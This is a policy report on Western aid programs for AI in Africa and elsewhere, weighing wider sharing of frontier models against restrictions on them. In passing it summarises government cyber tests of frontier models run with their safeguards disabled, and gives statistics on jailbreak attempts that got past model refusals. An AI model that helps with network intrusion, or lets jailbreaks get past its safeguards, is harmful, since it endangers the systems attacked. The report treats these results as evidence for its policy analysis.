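# Western aid programs for AI in developing countries, between sharing frontier AI and restricting it

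## What can be shared, and what restrictions hold back

Since 2020, Western governments and foundations have paid for artificial intelligence (AI) research labs, datasets, training, policy work and computing time in developing countries, especially in Africa. One program is AI for Development (AI4D), which Canada's International Development Research Centre began with Sweden's aid agency and now runs with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Another is the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the US State Department and eight companies announced in September 2024. This kind of aid, usually called capacity-building, pays for skills, institutions, data, computing and policy expertise so that recipients can do the work themselves. It is less clear how close the aid brings them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a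 few companies build. Frontier capability means being able to train, hold or freely use such a model, which a clinic does not gain by using a chatbot built on one.

Developing countries have asked for more than products. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, Okolo (2026) says the term covers computing infrastructure, support for local AI companies and technology transfer, among other things, and that the transfer should build local ability without creating dependence. These countries start far behind. By the World Bank's count, the United States has produced 62 percent of all notable AI models, and only three middle-income countries have produced any: China with 13 percent, India with 0.2 percent and Argentina with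 0.1 percent.

The argument for restricting frontier models is that they can also help attackers. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no weak path for a model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11 at $429.

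The test was easier for the attacker than a real company's network would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the controls that stop a public model from helping with attacks, so the result does not predict what an ordinary subscriber could do. But the run without safeguards is the relevant one for decisions about sharing, because a company that gives a model away, rather than hosting it, cannot keep the safeguards on.

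### From a finished application to a frontier model

Donors can share many kinds of AI resources. An application is a tool for a particular task. Compute means the chips and data centers needed to train and run a model, and compute credits are prepaid time on a company's cloud computers. API access lets people use a model over the internet while it runs on its owner's machines, so the owner can monitor their use and cut it off. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and open weights are published for anyone to download, run and alter. The table lists what donors can share, from least to most powerful.

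| What the donor hands over | What the recipient can do | Misuse it allows | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished application, such as a crop-disease classifier or a maternal health chatbot | One task | Little beyond the task itself, apart from abuse of users' data | Whoever hosts it; nobody, if it runs on the user's own phone |
| Training and datasets | Build and judge applications, write AI policy | Slight and indirect, for instance better surveillance tools | Nobody |
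| Compute credits | Train small models, adapt existing ones, run applications | Depends on the amount | The cloud company |
| API access to a frontier model | Most of what the model can do, on the owner's terms | Serious, if a user gets past the safeguards | The model's owner |
| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on the model in private | Whatever the model can do, without safeguards | Nobody |
| Chips | Train or run any model the chips can support | The same, plus resale to a country under export controls | Nobody in practice, though the seller can refuse further supplies |
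| The means to train a frontier model | Make such models without a supplier's consent | Everything above, with models that no outsider has tested | Nobody |

The order in this table is rough. A very large grant of credits would rank above API access, and the open weights of a weak model are less useful to an attacker than a strong model behind an API. The power of a form of aid also doesn't determine how easily the donor can reverse it. A donor can't take back a course in machine learning, for example, but there is little need to. The problems start with aid that is both powerful and permanent, which in this table means everything from open weights down.

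Gifts near the top of the table can still matter a good deal. Frontier models are known to be weak in "low-resource" languages, those with little text or speech to train on. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) finds that the share of AI users in countries where such languages prevail is about 20 percent lower than expected, after allowing for income and demography. This correlation doesn't prove that new datasets would close the gap, but it suggests that a subscription to the best model is less useful to many people than it appears, and that local data could supply part of what is missing. The World Bank similarly concludes that most developing countries may not need to build foundation models (the large general models on which others build applications) and can gain from adapting open-source ones.

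Cloud credits and chips both supply compute, but credits leave the provider with much more control. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, observe that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed, whereas physical chips go to the recipient outright. Credits also spare a poor university a large investment in hardware that it could not easily resell, but its research then depends on someone else's decision to renew the credits.

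API access gives a provider real but incomplete control over how its model is used. OpenAI reports that in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts that try to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 8.5 percent of the attempts on Astra still got through. OpenAI can respond when attempts get through, and it applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it judges to be higher risk.

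Releasing a model's weights removes those options permanently. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. On hacking tasks, the open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again a few times. AISI adds that these results do not show whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. It also notes that a hospital or ministry can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and that no company can later change or withdraw it. The models are also cheap, which helps attackers as well as health ministries. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with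 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Proposals for sharing more

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, Dennis and colleagues define "benefit sharing" as any effort to support and speed up international access to the gains from AI. They distinguish three approaches: sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the advantages of each approach in a summary with the same title.

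Sharing resources (compute, talent, data and knowledge of training methods) helps a country most if it wants to develop its own AI. It also carries the greatest risk of proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals, and it could slow progress at the frontier by diverting scarce inputs. Sharing access, for example through lower regional prices or subsidized applications, seems easier to arrange, provided that someone guards against malicious use. Sharing profits, perhaps through a global fund that holds shares in AI companies, gives recipients the most freedom to decide what they need. But companies and governments have little reason to agree to it, and money alone gives a country no part in shaping the technology.

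"Resources" is too broad a category to carry a single level of risk, because it includes both photographs of diseased cassava leaves and a warehouse of chips, and only the chips raise the security concern. The authors' practical advice makes finer distinctions than their scheme. They recommend starting now with basic digital infrastructure and applications that serve the UN's development goals, which they consider promising and low-risk, and leaving more ambitious sharing to international talks. The infrastructure matters because only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

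Donors may also have motives of their own. A government might share AI to speed up growth in poor countries or to help them decide their own technological future, but it might equally want to win allies and markets from a rival. An arrangement that suits a strategic donor can put the recipient at risk, since a country that depends on a foreign supplier is easier to pressure.

Two years earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had proposed a much fuller form of sharing in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops cutting-edge systems and distributes them. They modeled it partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve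 of reactor fuel for states that cannot buy it elsewhere. The Collaborative would price access fairly, adapt systems to neglected languages and places, and pay for the education and infrastructure that countries need to benefit from access. More speculatively, they thought that membership could reward countries for accepting safety rules, and that the partnership could use its AI models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers found them.

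The paper proposing the Collaborative raises two doubts about it. The first is that the obstacles that keep poor societies from benefiting from AI go much deeper than access, so the same money might do more good in ordinary development work. The second is that a system able to protect a power grid could also attack one, and a body meant to distribute AI widely will struggle to keep such a system contained. The paper suggests that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or require members to join a governance regime. Either measure would bring some limit on sharing back into the most generous of these plans. Zero Energy makes the worry about danger much more concrete than it was in 2023.

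### The Diffusion Rule

The US government went furthest in restricting access to frontier AI. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of certain advanced closed models. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cites the risk from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest computing clusters as the reason for the rule.

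*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) describes how the US diffusion rule divided countries into three tiers. Tier 1 held 18 close allies and chip-making countries, which could buy chips freely. Tier 3 held China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in Tier 2, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, and Okolo notes that they included most developing countries. Each Tier 2 country could import chips equivalent to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100, then the industry standard, through 2027. A single buyer could get up to 1,699 without a license, outside that total, and companies that met strict security conditions could install far more. Harithas reads the aim as keeping Tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set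 the frontier at 10^26 computing operations for a training run, ten times the level of models such as GPT-4.

For most recipients of aid these limits would hardly have mattered. Harithas puts the cost of the full national quota at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 a chip, so even the license-free amount comes to roughly $42 million, which few African universities were about to spend. The countries with real cause to complain were those planning large data centers, such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates. Harithas fairly argues that the rule still affected the rest, because barring a country from trying is different from telling it that it was never going to win. Resentment has practical effects too. The rule exempted open weights, and Harithas expected it to push Tier 2 countries toward open models, with China as the main supplier. *An Open Door*, from CSIS, the Washington think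 tank that also published Harithas, warns that export controls could turn developing countries toward China for the same technology.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised a formal notice and a replacement. Even if enforced, the rule would not have restricted applications, training or datasets, so a government could restrict chips and fund crop-disease classifiers in the same year without contradicting itself. The Biden administration had announced its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI four months before the rule.

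### Three tests for an aid program

One test of an aid program is whether it gives recipients something useful that they would otherwise lack. Much AI spreads without help. Clare and colleagues mention that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices are falling fast. A donor who pays for what the market was about to deliver has added little, even if the product is popular. The money is better spent on something like a speech dataset in a language that no company had a commercial reason to record.

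One question about an aid program is whether it withholds capability that could do serious harm. A list of what the program leaves out is weak evidence, because recipients may be able to get the same things elsewhere. A more useful question is whether the program brings anyone closer to running an Astra-class model with the safeguards off. Training courses and small grants of credits plainly do not, but API access might, to the extent that the owner's controls fail.

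Donors may hold back a capability on purpose, or they may fail to share it only because they neither own it nor can afford it. Recipients may not notice the difference, but it affects how long the limit will last. A limit caused by a small budget will change when the budget does, while a deliberate one can remain after prices fall, though recipients can argue with the people who set it. Good evidence that a limit is deliberate would be a funder's document that gives security as the reason, a condition in a grant agreement, or a refusal to provide something the funder could have supplied. The Diffusion Rule was clearly deliberate, since the Commerce Department published its reasons. If an aid agency never had a frontier model to give, its silence on the subject is poor evidence of a policy.

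## AI for Development in Africa, 2020 to 2026

AI4D predates the dispute over who may have frontier models. IDRC published a white paper on AI and human development in 2018, and in 2020 it launched AI4D Africa with Sida, Sweden's aid agency, with a budget of CAD 20 million. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, the money supported three policy research centers, three AI labs at public universities and nearly 100 innovations by local teams. AI4D's timeline lists other projects that began alongside it over the next two years, including CAD 15 million for AI in global health and CAD 3 million for an index that scores countries on responsible AI.

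Britain joined on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit was about the dangers of the most capable models, but the aid program ministers announced alongside it had different goals. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists at least eight AI labs at African universities, sound regulation in at least ten countries, AI that works in 46 African languages, lower barriers for African innovators, and more influence for at least five African countries in the global debate on AI. The partners also promised "home-grown" computing power. The announcement does not offer African countries a frontier model or mention withholding one from them.

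### The money

The totals quoted for this work don't all refer to the same thing. *UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa* (Lloyd, 2023) lists the separate pledges behind the headline total announced at Bletchley.

| Sum | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £80 million | November 2023 | The headline for all the Bletchley funders together |
| £38 million | November 2023 | The UK's pledge |
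| £20.5 million | November 2023 | IDRC's pledge |
| £24.7 million | November 2023 | The Gates Foundation's pledge |
| £20 million | 2024 | UK and Canadian money to extend AI4D to the Indo-Pacific |
| £63.6 million | April 2024 to March 2029 | AI4D's current phase, with £53 million from FCDO and £10.6 million from IDRC |

The three pledges add up to £83.2 million, so the headline figure is a rounded sum, and the funders never pooled the money. In IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023), Canada's share of the joint program with FCDO is CAD 11.2 million, about £7 million, or a third of what IDRC had pledged. The Indo-Pacific money accounts for most of the later growth. The UK's £38 million and the extra £20 million add up to £58 million, so the two announcements leave £5.6 million of the current total unexplained.

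The Gates Foundation's money is separate from the £63.6 million. The foundation works alongside AI4D through the AI4D Funders Collaborative, where IDRC, FCDO, the German development ministry and Gates agree on who will pay for what. USAID, the US aid agency, took part until the US government dismantled the agency. The group's clearest joint product so far is an £8 million hub for African languages, which AI4D and Gates are funding.

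### The first annual review

FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of the year to March 2025, is the best public account of what the money bought. FCDO's program lead and program manager led the review, and a colleague from their team checked it. They gave the program an A+, which on FCDO's scale means it moderately exceeded expectations.

The review lists 12 university labs in 11 countries, but the labs in Nigeria and Ethiopia did not exist yet. IDRC alone funds those in Mali and Burkina Faso. AI4D had 34 projects, 15 of them carried over from the first phase, and supported 19 graduate students. Grantees produced six datasets, and users downloaded data 513 times, all from the lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. The reviewers credit AI4D's evidence with informing 11 policies or regulations. They also list grantees who helped draft the African Union's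 AI strategy and the national strategies of six countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. FCDO and IDRC together spent about £7.5 million in the year.

The tools themselves reached 1,100 people. They were innovations from the first phase, mostly chatbots on sexual and reproductive health. BESHTE, for example, answers young Kenyans' questions about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang, and about 500 students had used it. The figure of 1,100 shows how early the program was in turning research into something people use. FCDO counts one of the nearly 100 first-phase innovations as having been scaled up. Dividing the year's spending by 1,100 would be unfair, since most of the new money went into setting up labs and networks.

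The A+ deserves little weight. Ten of the review's 23 output indicators had no target. Several others hit their targets exactly: 22 meetings with senior policymakers, 11 policies, and 85 researchers trained in inclusion. The 1,100 beneficiaries also match their milestone exactly, but FCDO says it used this first year to establish baselines for such outcomes, so the match is not evidence of success. For policy, the main measure will be how many countries improve on the Global Index on Responsible AI. AI4D pays for that index and also helps governments write the kind of policies it scores, so an improvement would need some outside confirmation.

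FCDO does not seem to have published a review for 2026. In September, *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) still cited the A+ as the latest score.

In early 2024, IDRC commissioned an outside evaluation of the first phase from the consultancy Genesis Analytics. FCDO's summary is favorable. Genesis described AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of ethical use, and recommended that it do more to connect its grantees with each other, with companies and with whoever needs the skills they teach. FCDO also concedes gaps between the principles of responsible AI and what projects do in practice. The summary does not cover how many of the innovations worked. Genesis has also supported AI4D's research on Africa's place in the AI economy, so it is not a complete outsider.

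### A mosquito classifier and a pregnancy help line

Two projects show what recipients can do with this aid more clearly than the totals do. In Ghana, a team at Kwame Nkrumah University set out to identify mosquito species by sound, so that health workers could target those that carry dangerous diseases. The team trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of model first developed for images, on 25,344 recordings of wingbeats. Such systems usually turn each recording into an image of its frequencies over time and learn which patterns belong to which species. FCDO reports a success rate of 92 percent but does not describe the test, which matters because a model that does well on laboratory recordings can do badly beside a noisy road.

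This is close to an ideal case for a donor. Few companies have a commercial reason to record Ghanaian mosquitoes, so the aid probably paid for something that would not otherwise exist. The model performs a single task, and nobody could use it to attack a power grid. It does not need continued supply from a foreign company. It also does not draw on frontier AI, and it is not obvious that a frontier model would have done the job better.

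PROMPTS, a harder and much larger case, is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers that Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, started in 2017. By February 2025 it had 3 million registered mothers and received about 12,000 questions a day, according to IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*. A nurse signs a woman up at a clinic, and the woman can then text questions at any hour. Software answers the simple ones. Alramamneh's *Technology in support of maternity* reports that about 7 percent of messages contain a danger sign, such as bleeding or fever, and that one of 13 staff then calls the woman. Jacaranda estimates that the program still makes errors in 30 percent of cases. A person takes over if the mother is unhappy with an answer, but she will not always know when an answer is wrong.

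The language model behind the service is based on Llama, from the American company Meta. The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health presents UlizaLlama* explains that Jacaranda built its first Swahili model, UlizaLlama, by further training the open-weight Llama 2. Later versions use Llama 3, according to Context, and the conference abstract *Demo* gives the same base for UlizaMama, the version that answers mothers' questions in Kenya. The local part is the Swahili, the health data and the rules for when a human steps in, while the general ability to handle language came from Meta's models.

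Meta can't take back a copy of Llama 3 that Jacaranda already has, since it lets users download the weights and run them on their own server. The model's worldwide license does have terms, and Meta might go to court if Jacaranda breached them. Meta could also stop publishing new models. PROMPTS would then keep working, but its base model would slowly fall behind unless Jacaranda switched to another developer's. Losing funding or the county governments' cooperation would hurt the service much sooner.

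PROMPTS has better evidence of usefulness than most AI4D projects. Alramamneh cites one study of over 700 women, in which those enrolled were twice as likely to attend postnatal visits, and another of over 6,000, which found better knowledge and preparation for birth. Both studies cover the whole service, including its reminders and human staff, so they can't show how much the language model adds, particularly as Jacaranda finished the current version only in 2024. It is also uncertain how much credit the donors deserve, because PROMPTS existed three years before AI4D, already used AI to sort messages in 2019, and received money from Google's foundation as well as from IDRC.

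The project is closer to general-purpose AI than the mosquito classifier is, but it adds very little danger, since anyone who wanted to misuse Llama could get it directly from Meta. IDRC also explains why it preferred a local model to a commercial one, which funders rarely do. It argues that commercial models usually lack the adaptations and safeguards needed to serve vulnerable women in poor districts. IDRC's concern here is the quality of the service, and it does not mention what might happen if a frontier model spread.

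### Compute for African researchers

Compute is the part of AI4D most likely to bring recipients near frontier capability, if any part can. FCDO's 2025 review describes a planned compute initiative co-funded by USAID and Gates, and talks with Canada's foreign ministry about more funding. A year later, the University of Cape Town announced the result in *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). With AI4D's support, the university will install a cluster of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, in its new data center. It aims to have the cluster running by about March 2027, with 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job and collect the results when their connection returns.

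The cluster will be too small to produce frontier AI in the sense that matters for proliferation, although the university says it will turn Africans into "creators of frontier AI". If AI4D spent its entire £63.6 million on H100 chips at $25,000 each, the price Harithas used in costing the Diffusion Rule, it could buy a little over 3,000 and would have nothing left for electricity, labs or students. Running day and night at 40 percent of their top speed, a common rate in practice, those chips would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold. The real cluster has only a fraction of that budget, which it must share with other expenses.

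Even without training its own models, a university with a decent cluster can run some open-weight models privately. The strongest of these were only months behind closed models in AISI's hacking tests, so the computing power AI4D provides could concern a safety-minded donor. The added risk still looks small, because the weights are already public and anyone with a credit card can rent the chips. A doctoral student in Kampala who has no credit card would gain considerably.

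### Did anyone mean to hold frontier AI back?

The risk section of FCDO's review, a natural place for such an intention, covers safeguarding (protecting people from abuse by those who run projects), partners in conflict zones, and the danger that a rush of money will overwhelm the few African institutions able to handle it. It does not discuss misuse of the AI that grantees build. That omission hardly matters for a mosquito classifier, but the Ghana lab also released recordings of regional accents in English, which a government might misuse to guess where a speaker comes from.

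The review contains one real security restriction. Canada no longer lets its public research funders support researchers who have ties to foreign institutions on an official list of Named Research Organizations. IDRC must apply the rule, expects it to have an effect mainly in the Indo-Pacific, and was studying publication records to see how many researchers it would exclude. The rule bars researchers with these ties from grants even for simple projects such as photographing cassava, but it does not restrict which AI models other grantees may use, including the most advanced.

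Neither the funders' announcements nor the review cites security as a reason for leaving out frontier models. If FCDO considered this, the most likely record is its business case, the internal document that justified the spending. Unless evidence of a security motive emerges, a simpler explanation is enough. FCDO and IDRC do not own frontier models and could not afford to build one, and their grantees asked for labs, data and chips.

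FCDO's later work also fits badly with a policy of sharing only harmless applications. In May 2026 the development minister announced a program to test AI in weather prediction, crop engineering and drug discovery (Chapman 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*). She called it a "modest investment", and FCDO plans only three to five projects (*AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*). But the program also pays PATH, a global health nonprofit, to work on "AI co-scientists", agents that propose scientific hypotheses and can draw on specialized models, such as those for designing proteins. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* mentions guided sessions in which global health researchers try such tools on their own problems. Biology is one of the fields where people worry most about misuse of AI, so a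 donor determined to share only safe applications would have been wary of it. The risk raised in PATH's *Using AI to Accelerate Global Health Research* is that scientists will waste time and money on tools that don't work.

### Safety, evidence and a shrinking budget

AI4D has taken up AI safety as a subject for African researchers to study. In October 2025 the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* introduced an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town, which is meant to build tools for detecting AI's harms in several African languages and give Africans more say in global rules. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025) calls it the twelfth lab in the network. FCDO had already counted twelve labs in April without this one, so either a planned lab had still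 not opened or the funders had changed how they count.

The other announcement that month may prove more valuable. FCDO, IDRC and the charity Community Jameel set up a £2.75 million alliance, with £1 million from FCDO, to run experiments on which AI tools improve people's lives in Africa and Asia. J-PAL and IDinsight, which specialize in such trials, will carry them out. Five years into AI4D, the funders were right to start paying for this evidence, because counting datasets and meetings can't provide it.

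AI4D's future funding is uncertain. The UK is cutting aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, and Bond (2025), the network of British aid charities, expects FCDO's program budget to fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. Vota finds only one line for digital work in the plans for the next three years, £70 million for the Global Tech directorate, and cannot tell whether it covers AI4D. FCDO's July 2026 development policy does not list digital technology among its priorities. By the time of the 2025 review, FCDO had paid out about £6.5 million of its £53 million for AI4D. To spend the rest by March 2029, it would have to pay out about £11.6 million a year, nearly double the first year's pace. If that money comes from Global Tech, AI4D would take about half of the directorate's budget.

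## The US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI and what followed it

Unlike AI4D, the American program offered direct use of frontier models. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI) in New York on 23 September 2024, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined the State Department as partners. The partners had three aims, which they called compute (access to AI models and computing credits), capacity (technical training) and context (local datasets).

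Blinken (2024), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, said that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity", because it served the US national interest and American firms and investors. He argued that viruses, rising temperatures and food shortages cross borders, so Americans gain when more people can use AI against them, and that good ideas for applications may come from anywhere. He also said that knowledge transfer was among the things foreign officials asked him for most. He did not mention China, but that summer his department had invited bids for a $3 million AI aid project funded by its Countering PRC Influence Fund (PRC is the People's Republic of China), the U.S. Department of State's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* (2024).

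### What went into the $100 million

The partners together promised "more than $100 million". The U.S. Department of State's fact sheet, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), lists the pledges but does not explain the total.

| Who pledged | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million | Planned aid for access to AI, including compute credits, if funds were available |
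| State Department | $23 million | Planned aid for wider AI programs, over half of it for democracy, human rights and justice |
| Amazon | $10 million | Cloud credits |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million | API access and team subscriptions to its Claude models, for government projects |
| OpenAI | $1 million to start | API credits |
| Google | $10 million | A share of $395 million in wider funding for AI training and projects |
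| Meta | Over $10 million | Grants, training and advertising credits for users of open models, 2024 and 2025 |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training |
| IBM | Up to $45 million | An extended pledge under an existing environmental program, to the end of 2028 |
| Microsoft | Over $12 billion | Data centers, internet connections and training, 2024 and 2025 |

Any total for the pledges is a reconstruction. They come to about $52 million if we count one year of Nvidia's training and leave out IBM, Microsoft and the $23 million for wider programs. Adding the $23 million brings the total to $75 million, and adding IBM's pledge brings it to $120 million. One year seems the right count for Nvidia, since *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative* (Berry, 2024) puts the company's pledge at about $10 million in all. (Berry also lists Apple as a member, but the State Department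 does not.) On these assumptions, the total passes $100 million only if it includes something like IBM's older pledge.

Microsoft's $12 billion is more than a hundred times the partnership's headline total, so the department evidently left most or all of it out. Microsoft is investing that money in data centers it expects to profit from, even if people in Africa and Southeast Asia benefit. At the launch, the company's vice chair, Brad Smith, also promised more than $500 million in free technology and computing for nonprofits in developing countries. The fact sheet doesn't mention this promise, although it is worth several times as much as the whole partnership.

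### Two million dollars of frontier access

Only the pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI were explicitly for frontier models. They total about $2 million, or 2 percent of the partnership's announced total. Divided equally among the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, that would be about $15,000 each.

Amazon's credits could have added to this, because recipients could spend them on frontier models through its Bedrock service, which rents out models from several developers, including Claude. They could just as easily spend them on storage or on training a crop-disease classifier. Meta's money supported people using Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could already download, so it paid for the skill to use a strong open model but added no new access to one. Part of Meta's support was advertising credits, which are more useful to a start-up looking for customers than to a researcher.

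The offer of frontier access was small but real. Blinken promised "cutting-edge AI models", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "our latest tools". Sarah Heck of Anthropic invited any government team to come forward, even two people in Uganda. A grant of credits limits how much a recipient can use a model, but does not restrict the recipient to older models. A ministry that kept its account would have moved on to better models as the companies released them, though the companies could also have closed the account.

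PGIAI's help was therefore more powerful than most of AI4D's, but much less permanent than an open-weight model like the one behind Jacaranda Health's help line in Kenya. Amazon's David Zapolsky presented that help line at the PGIAI launch as an example of what AI could do.

### The aid freeze

The partnership got as far as a call for projects, in a U.S. Department of State flyer that asked for expressions of interest by 31 January 2025. According to *Apply Now* (Vota, 2025), at least one project leader had to be affiliated with a government, and the project had to need Claude subscriptions, Anthropic API credits or Bedrock credits. Vota thought the call probably concerned Anthropic's $1 million, but Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK, 2025) linked it to the State Department's $10 million, so it was evidently hard to tell who was providing the money.

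On 20 January 2025, eleven days before the deadline, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. In July the government shut USAID, which had been due to spend part of the $33 million. Neither the State Department nor the companies seem to have announced any award under the call. Okolo, writing in January 2026, describes the partnership's status as unclear and later calls it "inoperational". The State Department's Global AI Research Agenda, which Blinken released at the same event, was not operating either. In July 2025 the department dismissed diplomats and experts from its cyberspace and digital policy bureau, which had run the $3 million call of 2024.

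The companies could keep their own pledges without the government, and they had begun some of the listed work before the launch. Amazon had trained 31 million people in cloud skills, and Nvidia's partners were giving start-ups in developing countries $60 million in cloud credits that year. This work may well have continued, but the partnership deserves little credit for it. Building data centers has proved harder. Okolo cites a report that Microsoft had not started construction on a planned $1 billion center in Kenya only months before it was due to open in May 2026. The fact sheet set no date for reporting on the pledges, so the partnership has no equivalent to even FCDO's weak annual review of AI4D.

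### From aid to exports

The Trump administration has focused on selling American AI abroad. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the American AI "stack", meaning all the layers from chips and data to models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration, which runs the program within Commerce, says it is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

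Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, announced several more offers for partner countries at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a National Champions Initiative, which would include partner countries' AI companies in the American packages. A new branch of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, would send people to help put AI applications to use. The Treasury would also start a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, though the announcement gives no amount.

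Kratsios argued that developing countries were falling behind in using AI and should adopt the best technology now, above all in health care, education, farming and public services. In his view, a country gains sovereignty by owning and controlling good technology and keeping sensitive data at home, and it need not make everything itself. According to MeriTalk, he said the United States was not seeking "vendor-lock-in" and countries could go on developing their own AI. Much of this is reasonable, since most countries cannot build the whole AI stack alone, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports, citing a study by Brookings and a European think tank. But the study also recommended using a variety of suppliers, which is hard to do if most layers come in one American package.

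The program has moved slowly. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce chose the first 33 packages on 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that US commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the packages will get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering the full stack.

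The delay also affects the volunteers. In February the administration spoke of up to 5,000 over five years, with the first at work by fall 2026. But according to the Peace Corps' *American Technology to Power Prosperity*, the agency identifies placements as countries begin to buy AI through the exports program, and the government chose the first packages only in mid-November. *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (Cravens, 2026) reports, citing an article in *The Atlantic*, that only countries buying from companies endorsed by Commerce can have volunteers. Cravens, who has long worked on technology in aid, calls this "corporate shilling". The condition is a poor way to allocate help, because a clinic that would benefit from a volunteer gets none if its government chose a cheaper Chinese system or adapted an open model itself.

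### Training future customers

The closest thing to a successor to PGIAI is a grant program, the U.S. Department of State's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It offers $4 million to one American organization, which would spend up to three years helping governments write AI strategies, training officials and supplying them with cloud credits. The department wants partners who will "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies". It will count the deals the project supports, their value and how many involve a US company. Applications closed on 11 May 2026, and the department does not seem to have named a winner.

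Some of this would be real capacity-building, because the department also wants officials who can maintain AI systems without outside consultants, a skill that would be useful with any supplier's products. The budget is close to that of the 2024 call, which also planned a single three-year award, but the purpose has changed more. The earlier call was for "rights-respecting" AI, whereas this one also aims to discourage what the department considers excessive regulation. Both budgets are much smaller than that of another aid offer of February 2026. Executive Gov reports that the State Department will spend up to $200 million, fifty times as much, to get AI-ready smartphones into use across the Indo-Pacific as an alternative to "high-risk vendors".

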